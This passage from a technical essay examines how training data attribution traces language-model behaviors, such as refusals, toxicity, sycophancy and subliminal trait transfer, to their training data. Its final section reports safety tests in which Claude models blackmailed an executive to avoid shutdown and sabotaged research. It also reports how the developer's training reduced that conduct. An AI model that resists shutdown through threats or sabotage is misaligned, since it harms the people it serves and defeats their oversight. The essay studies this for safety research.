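| WildGuard classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods ranked many of the refusals as if they were unsafe, while the classifier hardly changed. A developer who used such a ranking to remove harmful data could delete the examples that taught the model to refuse. To check for this, an analyst can mix known refusals into the candidate data and count how many rank near the top.

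A comparison with random selection needs more than one random sample. When Jiao and colleagues chose fine-tuning data for three benchmarks, LESS scored 60.0, 59.5 and 64.2, while random selection averaged 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6. On the first benchmark, the three random samples scored between 59.4 and 60.9, so a developer who compared LESS with only one of these samples could have reported either a gain or a loss.

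### Missing a known cause

An analyst can also test an attribution method on a behavior whose cause is already known. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two chat models on 20 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, mixed with different numbers of harmless examples. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful test requests after training on harmless examples alone and about 90% after training on a mixture, so the harmful examples clearly caused the increase. The team then used harmful answers as queries and checked whether each method ranked a harmful training example first.

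With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the influence functions succeeded at least 82% of the time. With 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, the success rate on Llama 2 fell to 7.3% for DataInf, a fast approximation, and 0.3% for LiSSA, the iterative method that Koh and Liang used. Guessing would have succeeded 8% of the time. LiSSA's rate is too far below that to be noise, so something was systematically pushing harmless examples to the top. For an answer about insider trading, LiSSA ranked an explanation of linear regression first. A simple comparison of activations ranked a harmful example first 97.7% of the time.

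The influence functions also had trouble matching test sentences to training sentences with the same emotion, and finding training examples that contained the same hidden trigger phrase when there were several triggers. But they matched the type of calculation in arithmetic at least 94% of the time.

One of the three causes Li and colleagues propose is that damping overwhelms the curvature of the loss, which is noticeable in only a few directions. This would reduce the influence function to little more than a gradient dot product, and the two often performed alike in these experiments. However, training gradients tend to lie in those few directions, so the explanation also requires damping to be large compared with the curvature there. The team illustrated the damping effect with simulated matrices.

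Another proposed cause is that nobody can say exactly when fine-tuning has converged, and the accuracy of the influence functions varied between checkpoints. The third is that changes in parameters don't correspond to changes in behavior. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters the same distance, about 0.13, although only the harmful data changed its safety. But distance doesn't measure direction, which an influence function also depends on, so two parameter changes of the same size can receive very different scores.

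Later retraining results show that attribution doesn't always fail this way. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 training examples that LESS flagged most strongly and report that the retrained model was safer. Removing highly ranked data also reduced harmful behavior in the bad-advice and OLMo 2 experiments. Li and colleagues tested particular approximations on small adapters, and mostly judged rankings by the examples' categories rather than their measured effects. Their results are still a good reason to test an implementation on a planted cause before trusting it. The planted examples should be about as rare as the real ones are likely to be, since the same methods looked reliable when half the data was harmful.

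### Toxic passages in ordinary documents

Long pretraining documents are a further problem because they may contain only a few harmful sentences. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text. They averaged the gradients of many toxic completions to form the query, scored the training data with EK-FAC, removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

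Simple filters did better. On the same model, removing texts with banned words lowered the main toxicity measure from 0.557 to 0.413, a drop of 26%, and removing texts that a toxicity classifier flagged lowered it to 0.339. (The measure is the highest toxicity score among 25 completions of a prompt, averaged over prompts.)

Coalson and colleagues found that the top documents often contained many common tokens, such as punctuation and "the", that had nothing to do with toxicity. To cancel these out, they subtracted the average gradient of safe completions from the query. They also scored each token separately:

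score of token j = (toxic query gradient − safe query gradient)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(token j)

A document's total score can mislead. In an invented example, one document has 20 toxic tokens that score 1 each and 980 others that average −0.02, for a total of 20 − 19.6 = 0.4. Another has 1,000 harmless tokens that score 0.001 each, for a total of 1. The harmless document ranks higher, although none of its tokens matters much.

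Choosing only the highest-scoring tokens wasn't enough, so the team first ranked documents by how many of their tokens scored in the top 1% and by the sum of those scores, which gives less weight to documents with one or two odd tokens. It then worked down the list, selecting the high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbors until it had 2% of all tokens, and trained a model with a penalty for assigning those tokens a high probability. The toxicity measure fell from 0.557 to 0.101. Fluency also fell slightly, and it fell more in larger models.

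The improvement is large, but it combines a better ranking with a stronger intervention. The word and classifier filters only removed text, while the new method trained the model against it. A cleaner test of the attribution would apply the same penalty to tokens chosen by a classifier and to tokens chosen at random. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the classifier that selected the toxic queries also measured the result. The team partly addressed this by scoring the completions with a second classifier, built to detect subtler toxicity. On that classifier, a one-billion-parameter model's toxicity score fell from 0.548 to 0.245 with the new method and to 0.404 with ordinary classifier filtering.

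### Gradient size, fluency and chance

Examples with very large gradients can top a dot-product ranking for almost any query. When Jiao and colleagues searched for unsafe examples using the one-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient cosine, which ignores gradient length, scored 0.686, and the dot product scored 0.550. The obvious control is to rank examples by gradient length alone, without a query.

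*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) applied this control to reinforcement learning, where researchers have rarely tested attribution. It is a small, single-author preprint that covers one 1.5-billion-parameter model and an artificial behavior. Brief supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps, a random half of the model's responses could earn a large bonus for containing QZXBT.

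In a closely matched earlier setup, removing the responses that earned the bonus lowered the rate of the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other responses at random had no effect. The rewarded responses were therefore a cause of the behavior, and a good attribution method should find them. Each method selected as many responses as had earned the bonus, and the table shows what share of its selections had earned it.

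| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine with the query | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Gradient cosine did more than four times as well as chance, but gradient size alone did about equally well and beat it in two of the three runs. Without the gradient-size row, a report would make gradient cosine look successful.

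The training algorithm, GRPO, explains why. It samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses all earn 0, they produce no gradient because their rewards don't differ. If one of them earns a bonus of 8, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so the responses get weights of 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The bonus therefore creates a gradient, which will show up in a ranking by size whatever the query is.

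Both rankings had identified the steps that trained the model rather than the responses that taught the behavior. Among the early steps that produced a gradient, cosine scored 0.473 in the first run, compared with 0.472 for chance. No method could have done much better, because the software stored one gradient for all the responses in a step. An analyst can find such a limit in advance by calculating the score a perfect method would get from the stored data.

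Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response, using newly generated responses because the training logs hadn't kept the original text. Each method's score was how often it ranked a response containing QZXBT above one without it from the same group, with guessing scoring 0.5. By this point, 82 to 93% of the responses contained QZXBT, so the model gave a low probability to a response without it. Ranking the responses by average log-probability, a measure of fluency, scored 0.724 in the third run. Gradient size scored 0.721 and gradient cosine 0.669.

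Nautiyal removed the part of each score that fluency could predict. Cosine then scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Gradient size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737, so neither measure worked consistently. When the model from the second run generated new responses, cosine fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is too close to 0.5 to distinguish from guessing. The 95% interval around the original figure, 0.548 to 0.700, covered only variation among the responses in one sample. Someone who ran the experiment once could have reported either success or failure, so a reliable result needs several training runs and several samples of responses from each.

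The result also depended on how Nautiyal constructed the query. One version placed QZXBT at the start of an invented reply, while another used the places where QZXBT occurred in the model's own responses. The gradient of the QZXBT tokens aligned with the version from real responses in all three runs, with cosines of 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. With the invented reply, the cosines were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. Both versions contain the same token, so the shared token alone can't explain the difference. This is a reason to build refusal queries from answers the model actually gave, since a stock sentence such as "I can't help with that" may occur in a different context.

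Only the token-level signal held in every run. In a whole response, the few tokens that carry the behavior contribute little to the gradient, which fits what Coalson and colleagues found in long documents. But the test used one artificial token, whereas a refusal or a sycophantic answer may be spread over many. The test also didn't establish that token-level scores can identify the rewarded responses.

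A software error can make an attribution fail before scoring begins. An early version of Nautiyal's program stored only the first 65,536 parameters of each gradient, which left out the ones for the trigger token. Anyone who compresses or truncates gradients should check that the parameters relevant to the behavior are still included.

### Causes spread across the whole dataset

Even an accurate ranking of training examples won't help much if no small group of them caused the behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it. For a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% before preference tuning to 32% afterwards.

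The preference data contained no obvious source. The user corrected a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 examples, and the model did not give up a correct answer in any of them. Accepted answers also endorsed the user's view slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%), as rated by a language-model judge.

Blank and colleagues then ranked the pairs with the activation method that Xiao and Aranguri had used on OLMo 2. Removing as many as 60,000 of the top-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although removing 30,000 had sharply reduced OLMo 2's harmful compliance. The ranking could have been poor, or the cause could have been spread across many pairs, so the team needed other evidence.

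Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen preference pairs produced the full level of sycophancy, which implies that a developer could discard over 70% of the data without reducing it. Researchers also selected the 25,000 pairs predicted to teach sycophancy most strongly, using a method that compares how a system prompt changes the probability of each answer. Models trained on these pairs were hardly more sycophantic than models trained on 25,000 random ones. The method worked on a different preference dataset, so it probably failed here because of the data.

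The team found the source by checking which models had written the answers. In nearly half the dataset, Qwen3-32B wrote every accepted answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Keeping the same prompts and answers but swapping which answers were accepted and which were rejected lowered the rate to 0.6%.

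Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so other differences that come with size may explain part of this correlation. The study covers only one form of sycophancy, in models with seven or eight billion parameters.

A claim about how the developers built the dataset would have been well supported here, but a list of the top ten pairs would have been nearly meaningless. When removing highly ranked data has no effect, an analyst should train on random subsets of several sizes. If a random third of the data produces the whole behavior, the analyst should next examine what the examples have in common, such as who or what wrote them.

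### Choosing the method that suits the claim

Different attribution methods can give different answers for the same model and query. Schoenegger and Roth (2026, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*) compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination.

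Rankings from methods of different kinds had little in common, and those from gradients and text embeddings were almost uncorrelated. A less strict test used one method's scores to predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions between methods of the same kind were often more than 75% accurate. Between different kinds, only word-based and embedding methods predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy.

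Agreement between two gradient methods is weak confirmation, because they may share errors. Agreement between different kinds of method can mislead too. When Schoenegger and Roth read some of the results, they found that gradient, activation and embedding methods all sometimes grouped safety refusals with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. Both are ways of not answering a question, but they have little else in common. An analyst could expose this confusion by including knowledge-cutoff statements in the candidate data as a control.

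The disagreement between methods also lets a developer pick the one that supports a preferred conclusion, a risk that Schoenegger and Roth raise themselves. Suppose each ranking has a 5% chance of putting a favored dataset on top by accident. A developer who tries four methods with five queries gets 20 rankings. If the rankings are independent, the probability that at least one puts the dataset on top by accident is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developer can guard against this by writing down the method, query and settings before computing the ranking, and by reporting every ranking tried.

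Schoenegger and Roth didn't test which method was right, and they studied only models fine-tuned with adapters. Retraining can settle a disagreement between methods if the analyst removes each method's top-ranked examples in turn and compares the effects. The controls that need less compute can first rule out some rankings.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The top texts repeat words from the query | Shared wording | Run a keyword search; change the names or wording |
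| Refusals rank among the harmful examples | Shared topic or style | Add known refusals and count how many rank near the top |
| Unrelated texts rank first | Poor estimates | Plant a few examples with a known effect; compare with guessing |
| Long documents of ordinary text rank highly | The query rewards common words, or many small scores add up | Subtract a safe query; score tokens separately |
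| A different query gives much the same ranking | Gradient size | Rank by gradient length alone |
| The highest-ranked responses are also the most probable | Fluency | Rank by probability alone; compare equally probable responses |
| Known examples of the behavior score near zero | The query has the wrong context, or the stored gradients omit relevant parameters | Build the query from real responses; check which parameters the software stored |
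| The result changes when someone repeats it | Chance | Use several training runs and several samples from each |
| Removing the top examples changes nothing | A diffuse cause or a poor ranking | Train on the top examples alone and on random subsets; swap the accepted and rejected answers |
| Another method gives a different list | The methods measure different things | Choose the method in advance, report every attempt and retrain |

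## Why an origin might predict behavior in new situations

Suppose a developer has traced a model's refusals to a set of training examples and confirmed the result by retraining. Predicting what the model will do with new kinds of request takes a further argument:

1. The refusals depend on these examples.
2. The examples share a feature F, such as a description of physical harm.
3. Therefore the model will also refuse new requests that have F, and it may comply with harmful requests that lack it.

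Retraining can show that the refusals depend on the examples, and reading the examples can suggest what they share. But the conclusion follows only if the model learned to respond to F rather than to something else the examples have in common.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a model learned something other than the intended lesson. The model was Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose post-training data AllenAI has published. About 11,000 of its training prompts teach it to push back against the user. About 250 of these ask about inventions that never happened, such as James Watt's invention of the airplane, and the answers correct the mistake. But the finished model also rejected true claims phrased the same way. When a user asked what year Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it.

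Someone reading the 250 examples would probably take F to be a false claim, but the model had partly learned to respond to the form of the question. To test this, Murray and colleagues varied the number of these examples used in training. Training on fewer made the model reject fewer true claims, and so did adding correctly answered questions about real inventions. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

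The added questions helped because they separated two features that had always occurred together. An analyst therefore has to compare the influential examples with each other and with the rest of the training data. If a feature is just as common in requests the model learned to answer, it is unlikely to trigger refusal.

Murray and colleagues also used features of the data to predict failures on new prompts. In one of Tülu 3's math datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX (a code for typesetting formulas), compared with 0.07% in its other math data. 65% of that dataset's answers use a Python algebra library that the finished model cannot run. When the team added LaTeX to other math problems without changing their content, the model used the library 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it made up the library's output, often wrongly.

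In another test, the team rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, many of which ask for a one-word answer. The model's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which has different training data, hardly changed on the same questions, so the new style had not simply made them harder.

These results support the argument, with two reservations. The team found the features by matching written descriptions of prompts and answers, not by computing influence, so only the experiments that changed the data show what caused the behavior. The team also generally started from failures and then looked in the data for an explanation. The results therefore show that a shared feature can predict new failures, but not how often a feature chosen from the data alone would.

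### What the effect of one example says about new cases

Learning theory proves a link between the effect of single training examples and performance on new ones. Let θ(S) be the parameters that result from training on a set S. Let S′ be the same set with one example replaced by a new example z′ from the same source. Then

expected test loss − expected training loss = average of [L(z′, θ(S)) − L(z′, θ(S′))]

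where the average covers random choices of the training set and the new example. In the first term on the right, the model has never trained on z′, so its average loss on z′ is the expected test loss. In the second term it has trained on z′. Since z′ comes from the same source as the example it replaced, S′ is just another random training set, and the average loss on z′ is the expected training loss.

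If replacing one training example has little effect on average, the expected gap between training and test loss is small, and the reverse is also true. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) proved this in *Stability and Generalization* for training procedures that ignore the order of the examples. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) proved a version that averages over every position in the training set, so it also covers procedures where order matters, such as language model training.

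The result applies, for example, to a hypothetical model that has memorized the correct response to every request in its training data but guesses whether to refuse any other request. It makes no errors on the training requests and is wrong on half of the new ones, so the gap between the two error rates is 50 percentage points. Adding a new request to the training data lowers the error on that request from 50% to zero, a reduction equal to the gap.

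The other model refuses any request that contains the word "bomb". In its training data, every harmful request contains that word and no harmless request does. New requests from the same source follow the same pattern, so the model makes no errors on them either. Replacing one training example changes nothing, and the gap is zero. But the model would still help someone poison a neighbor if the request didn't contain the word "bomb".

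The proof assumes that the training and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Post-training data doesn't meet this condition, because developers assemble it from separate datasets and users ask for things that none of them contain. A small gap also doesn't mean a model is good. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note, a learning rule that ignores its data and always returns the same model has no systematic gap, but that model can be useless.

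### Memorization as self-influence

The effect in that formula is an example's effect on the model's performance on that same example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use the version with removal to define memorization:

memorization of z = P(correct on z after training with z) − P(correct on z after training without z)

This is influence with the training example itself as the query, or self-influence. If a model refuses a training request 95% of the time and would refuse it 90% of the time without that example, the score is 0.05, and other examples taught it nearly everything it needed. If the second figure is 10%, the score is 0.85, and the model has memorized the refusal. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) points out that the average memorization score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. (Strictly, the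 test accuracy is that of a model trained on one example fewer.)

Refusals that depend on memorized examples may still carry over to new requests, because memorization can help with new cases. Feldman models data as a mixture of many types, some so rare that the training set contains only one example of them. A learner can't distinguish a lone example that is a fluke from one that represents a type that will come up again, so it has to memorize both kinds to get close to the best possible accuracy. In one calculation with 50,000 types, the second most common type is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their type, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible.

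Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on images. Removing each training image in turn would have required millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 models on random 70% samples of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They gave each image a memorization score by comparing the models that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Leaving these out lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for an equally large random set.

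They also looked for memorized training images that had a large effect on a particular test image. They found such images for 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had a large effect, and it usually looked like the test image. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the same theory on language tasks, using influence functions to measure memorization.

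If refusals work in a similar way, one memorized refusal about a rare toxin could protect against other requests about that toxin. The protection would be narrow, and it would disappear if the developer dropped that example from the next version of the training data. But memorization might sometimes protect more broadly. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that memorizing rare examples can help it handle new combinations of their features, including some outside the training distribution.

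### Two models that refuse equally often

Two hypothetical models each refuse 98 of 100 harmful test requests. For each model, an analyst adds up the positive influence on refusal and calculates each training example's share of the total. The effective number of examples is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. It equals the actual number when all the shares are equal, and it is close to 1 when one example has nearly all the influence.

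| Model | Shares of the influence | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 examples with 16% each, 200 with 0.1% each | 5 × 0.16² + 200 × 0.001² = 0.1282 | 7.8 |
| B | 1,000 examples with 0.1% each | 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001 | 1,000 |

Models A and B get the same test results, but their influence shares differ. If model A's five main examples all concern explosives, an evaluator has a reason to test it on poisons and fraud. Model B seems to have learned from a much wider range of examples, so its refusals seem more likely to carry over to new topics.

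Now suppose that all 1,000 of model B's examples contain the word "bomb". The effective number is still 1,000, because it doesn't depend on how different the examples are. If the analyst groups the examples by keyword before calculating the shares, model B's effective number drops to 1. If model A's five examples cover five kinds of harm and have no distinctive words in common, model A may have the broader basis for refusing. However, the analyst has to choose how to group the examples, and grouping them by keyword won't reveal a shared sentence structure.

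Errors in the scores can also make an origin look broad. If the scores of 1,000 examples were pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution, about 500 would be positive, and their effective number would be about 320. An analyst should therefore compare the result with the effective number for a query unrelated to refusal.

Even an accurate effective number doesn't determine how far a behavior spreads. Only 220 of the roughly 940,000 examples in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data teach the model who made it, yet Murray and colleagues found that it sometimes attributed other companies' models to AllenAI too. Paulo and colleagues found that a few hundred examples of bad advice were enough to cause emergent misalignment. Model A's five examples might have activated a general concept of harm that the model learned in pretraining, and larger models seem to draw more on such abstract concepts.

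### Several rules that fit the same data

An origin may not predict behavior in new situations because the same training data can fit several rules, a problem known as underspecification. Model B could have learned to refuse requests for help with violence or to refuse any request containing "bomb", since both rules fit all 1,000 examples. The same examples could rank highly in either case, so the ranking doesn't show which rule the model learned. Murray and colleagues argue that post-training data is prone to this problem because it demonstrates a behavior but rarely specifies exactly when the model should use it.

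The outcome may then depend on details of training other than the data's content, such as the random seed. Two training runs could produce models that score 98% on the same test but follow different rules. To check, a developer can train with several seeds and compare the models on requests where the rules call for different responses. If the models behave differently, the data alone didn't determine the rule, and the developer can't use the data's origin to predict which rule a particular model follows.

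The objection is correct, but attribution can still help identify which rules to test. For model B, three requests are enough to show the difference.

| Request | If the model refuses help with violence | If the model refuses the word "bomb" |
|---|---|---|
| How to build a pipe bomb | Refuses | Refuses |
| How to poison a neighbor | Refuses | Complies |
| How to make bath bombs | Complies | Refuses |

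A standard safety test consists mostly of requests like the first, which can't distinguish the rules. An evaluator who knows that all the influential examples contain the same word has a reason to try the other two kinds of request.

### Traits that the training text doesn't show

Another objection is that people who read the data may not be able to see the relevant feature. Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that a language model can pass on a preference for an animal through sequences of numbers, an effect they call subliminal learning. A teacher model that prefers the animal writes the sequences, and the researchers remove any that contain anything but numbers. A student model trained on the remaining sequences then names that animal more often when asked for its favorite. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up a trait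 related to the teacher's.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the student has to start from the same base model as the teacher to pick up its preference. Most of the effect comes from "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. If training ignores those positions, the student mostly fails to pick up the preference.

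Attribution doesn't depend on what a text means, so in principle it could find the responsible numbers. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), using three models with three animals each. They ranked the training tokens with EK-FAC and trained separate students on the highest- and lowest-ranked tenths. The two students differed by 25 to 130% of the effect of training on all the data. Gradient cosine and a variant that subtracts its scores for other animals did worse, with no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

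The results depended heavily on the model and the animal. For dogs on Qwen2.5-3B, the highest-ranked tenth of the tokens produced the whole effect. For elephants on the same model, the ranking was much less reliable, although the data contained about the same share of divergence tokens. Ranking entire number sequences instead of tokens worked less well, and on OLMo 3 no method clearly succeeded for any animal except dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

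When the method works, it establishes that the behavior depends on certain numbers, but reading those numbers tells an analyst nothing about what else the student will do. The analyst could find them only by building a query about dogs, which requires already suspecting a preference for dogs. A hidden tendency that nobody suspected would have no query. (Divergence tokens have a similar limitation, because finding them requires access to teachers with other preferences.)

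Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give reasons to think the effect is fragile. LoRA is a common type of adapter, and its rank determines how many parameters it has. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model that was told to love wolves. Before fine-tuning, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about its favorite animal. Afterwards the figure was 1% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. For the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters instead of an adapter. This also illustrates underspecification, since the same training task produced very different students depending on adapter size.

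The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The students had trained with Qwen's default prompt, which includes the model's name. Without that prompt, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. In similar experiments with cats and eagles, turning the adapter off only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. Consistent with the argument, the behavior extended to situations that shared a feature with the training data and mostly did not appear in situations without it. But the feature was a line of standard text that an analyst would probably have skipped.

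These findings limit the objection but don't remove it. Nief and colleagues studied only open models and mostly animal preferences. OpenAI's models show the effect more consistently, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies. Some kinds of hidden transfer also happen without a shared base model, since the OLMo model that Blank and colleagues studied became more sycophantic after training on answers from Qwen models.

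### Using an origin to choose what to test

Influence scores are also specific to the query. The examples that most affect refusals about bombs may have little to do with refusals about fraud. Similarly, in Feldman and Zhang's study, most of the strongly affected test images each depended on a single training image of its own. The wording of the query can also matter. When Weckbecker and colleagues scored individual tokens, EK-FAC worked better with one-word answers as the query than with longer answers that a model had written. The scores also depend on the model, so a ranking from one model may not apply to another.

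Ruis and colleagues compared influence rankings across math questions. The same comparison across several kinds of harmful request can show whether the refusals share a basis, but not whether that basis covers a kind of request left out of the comparison. Giving the model a request of that kind to see whether it refuses takes far less compute than calculating the request's influence scores.

Attribution can help an analyst choose tests, but it can't replace them. An analyst who has found an origin should write down the feature that the influential examples share, at least one other rule that would fit the same examples, and new requests for which the rules would lead to different responses. Before running the model on those requests, the analyst should also record how they expect it to respond. For model B, the analyst might predict that it will refuse at least 90% of requests that mention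 bombs but fewer than half of equally harmful requests about poison. If it refuses both at the same rate, the keyword explanation is wrong, even if the training examples seemed to support it.

A fair test also needs a comparison, because an experienced evaluator might have thought of the poison requests anyway. One person could write test requests after reading the influential examples, while another writes the same number after seeing only the model's answers. If the first set doesn't uncover more failures than the second, the attribution didn't help the search.

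Outsiders can run this kind of test even when the training data is secret. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, but they could not trace the cause without the training data. If a developer claims that its model's refusals come from varied examples of real harm, anyone with access to the model can test what that claim implies without seeing the examples. The model should refuse harmful requests in unfamiliar wording and answer harmless ones that contain alarming words.

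## What safety training shows about origin and generalization

In a 2025 safety test, Claude Opus 4 managed the email of a fictional company. Emails in the inbox showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), and several other companies' models did so about as often. In *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, Anthropic explained where it thinks the behavior came from and how it changed its safety training in response. The experiments compare training data that resembles the test with data that doesn't, so they help judge whether what a model learns carries over to new situations.

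### Three explanations for the blackmail

Anthropic considered three hypotheses:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behavior.
2. Training for other purposes, such as coding, had generalized badly.
3. Safety training had a gap. It hadn't taught Claude how to act in such a situation, so the model fell back on habits from pretraining.

Anthropic now thinks the third explanation is largely right. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model couldn't use tools such as an email account. Under this explanation, Claude treated the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI characters in such stories tend to do.

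In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Safety training had apparently tied good behavior to the Claude character. But the model still misbehaved quite often under its own name, so this tie explains only part of the problem.

In a second experiment, Anthropic changed the safety training itself. It kept the users' harmful requests the same but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Misbehavior on the blackmail-type tests fell somewhat faster during this training. This fits the idea of a gap, since the additions made the training look more like work with tools without showing the model how to behave in the tests.

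The company also trained a base model (one without post-training) on 14 million tokens of fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document describing how Claude should think and behave. After the same conversational training, this model misbehaved less than one not trained on the stories, although the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a much larger collection of stories and other documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

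These experiments show that the habits a model brings from pretraining matter, but they can't establish where the blackmail came from, because stories about a well-behaved AI could reduce blackmail whatever its cause. Anthropic did not rank pretraining documents by their influence on the blackmail messages, or remove science fiction and retrain. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI before pretraining, and their much smaller model made fewer misaligned choices. Vetter and colleagues, however, got little misalignment from web pages about villains.

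The evidence against the other two hypotheses comes mainly from reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model. Misalignment kept falling during training, even in a version that had not been trained on the documents about the constitution. If the safety training rewarded blackmail, more of it should have made the behavior worse. But the company used only tasks that target harmlessness, which it expected to reduce misalignment. The result is therefore evidence against the first hypothesis but only weak evidence against the second, which concerns training for other skills. Running the coding and other tasks with and without suspect items would test the second hypothesis better.

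Press reports made the claim sound firmer than it was. The Next Web wrote that the company "has traced" the behavior to science fiction in the training data, and Ars Technica used the word "blames" in its headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Anthropic is partly responsible, because it said in a post on X that it believed the "original source" was internet text portraying AI as evil (quoted from TechCrunch in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*). The technical account says more cautiously that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

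### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

Anthropic first tried training on scenarios like those in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. It had Claude write tens of thousands of situations in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. It then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option. The rate of misaligned actions, averaged over the tests, fell only from 22% to 15%.

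Changing the answers worked better. The team generated them with a system prompt telling the model to value honesty, openness and human decisions, then deleted that prompt before training. The assistant in these answers still declined but now explained its ethical reasons, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

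| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 further | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, assistant also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The company concludes that reasons matter more than actions. Results were similar when it cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. But besides changing the reasons, the temporary system prompt may have made the assistant more cautious or more deferential, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

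In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma. In one example, the person in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks how far to let automated defenses act without human approval. The assistant has no tools, and nobody threatens to shut it down. A model trained on three million tokens of such conversations did as well on the tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of near-copies of those tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behavior, where training on either set of near-copies had brought no improvement.

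This result depended on more than the subject of the advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer after comparing it with the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. A list of influential examples labeled "ethical advice" would therefore not show what made them work. Paulo and colleagues similarly found that examples of bad advice with the same label had very different effects.

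### Why a test close to the training data shows less

Suppose a model completes 20 test runs without a misaligned action. It may have learned a broad rule against harming people to reach a goal, or a narrow rule that covers only the kind of conversation in its training data. Assume that a model behaves well in 99% of runs where its rule applies and in 78% of runs where it doesn't. The 78% figure is the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 without extra training.

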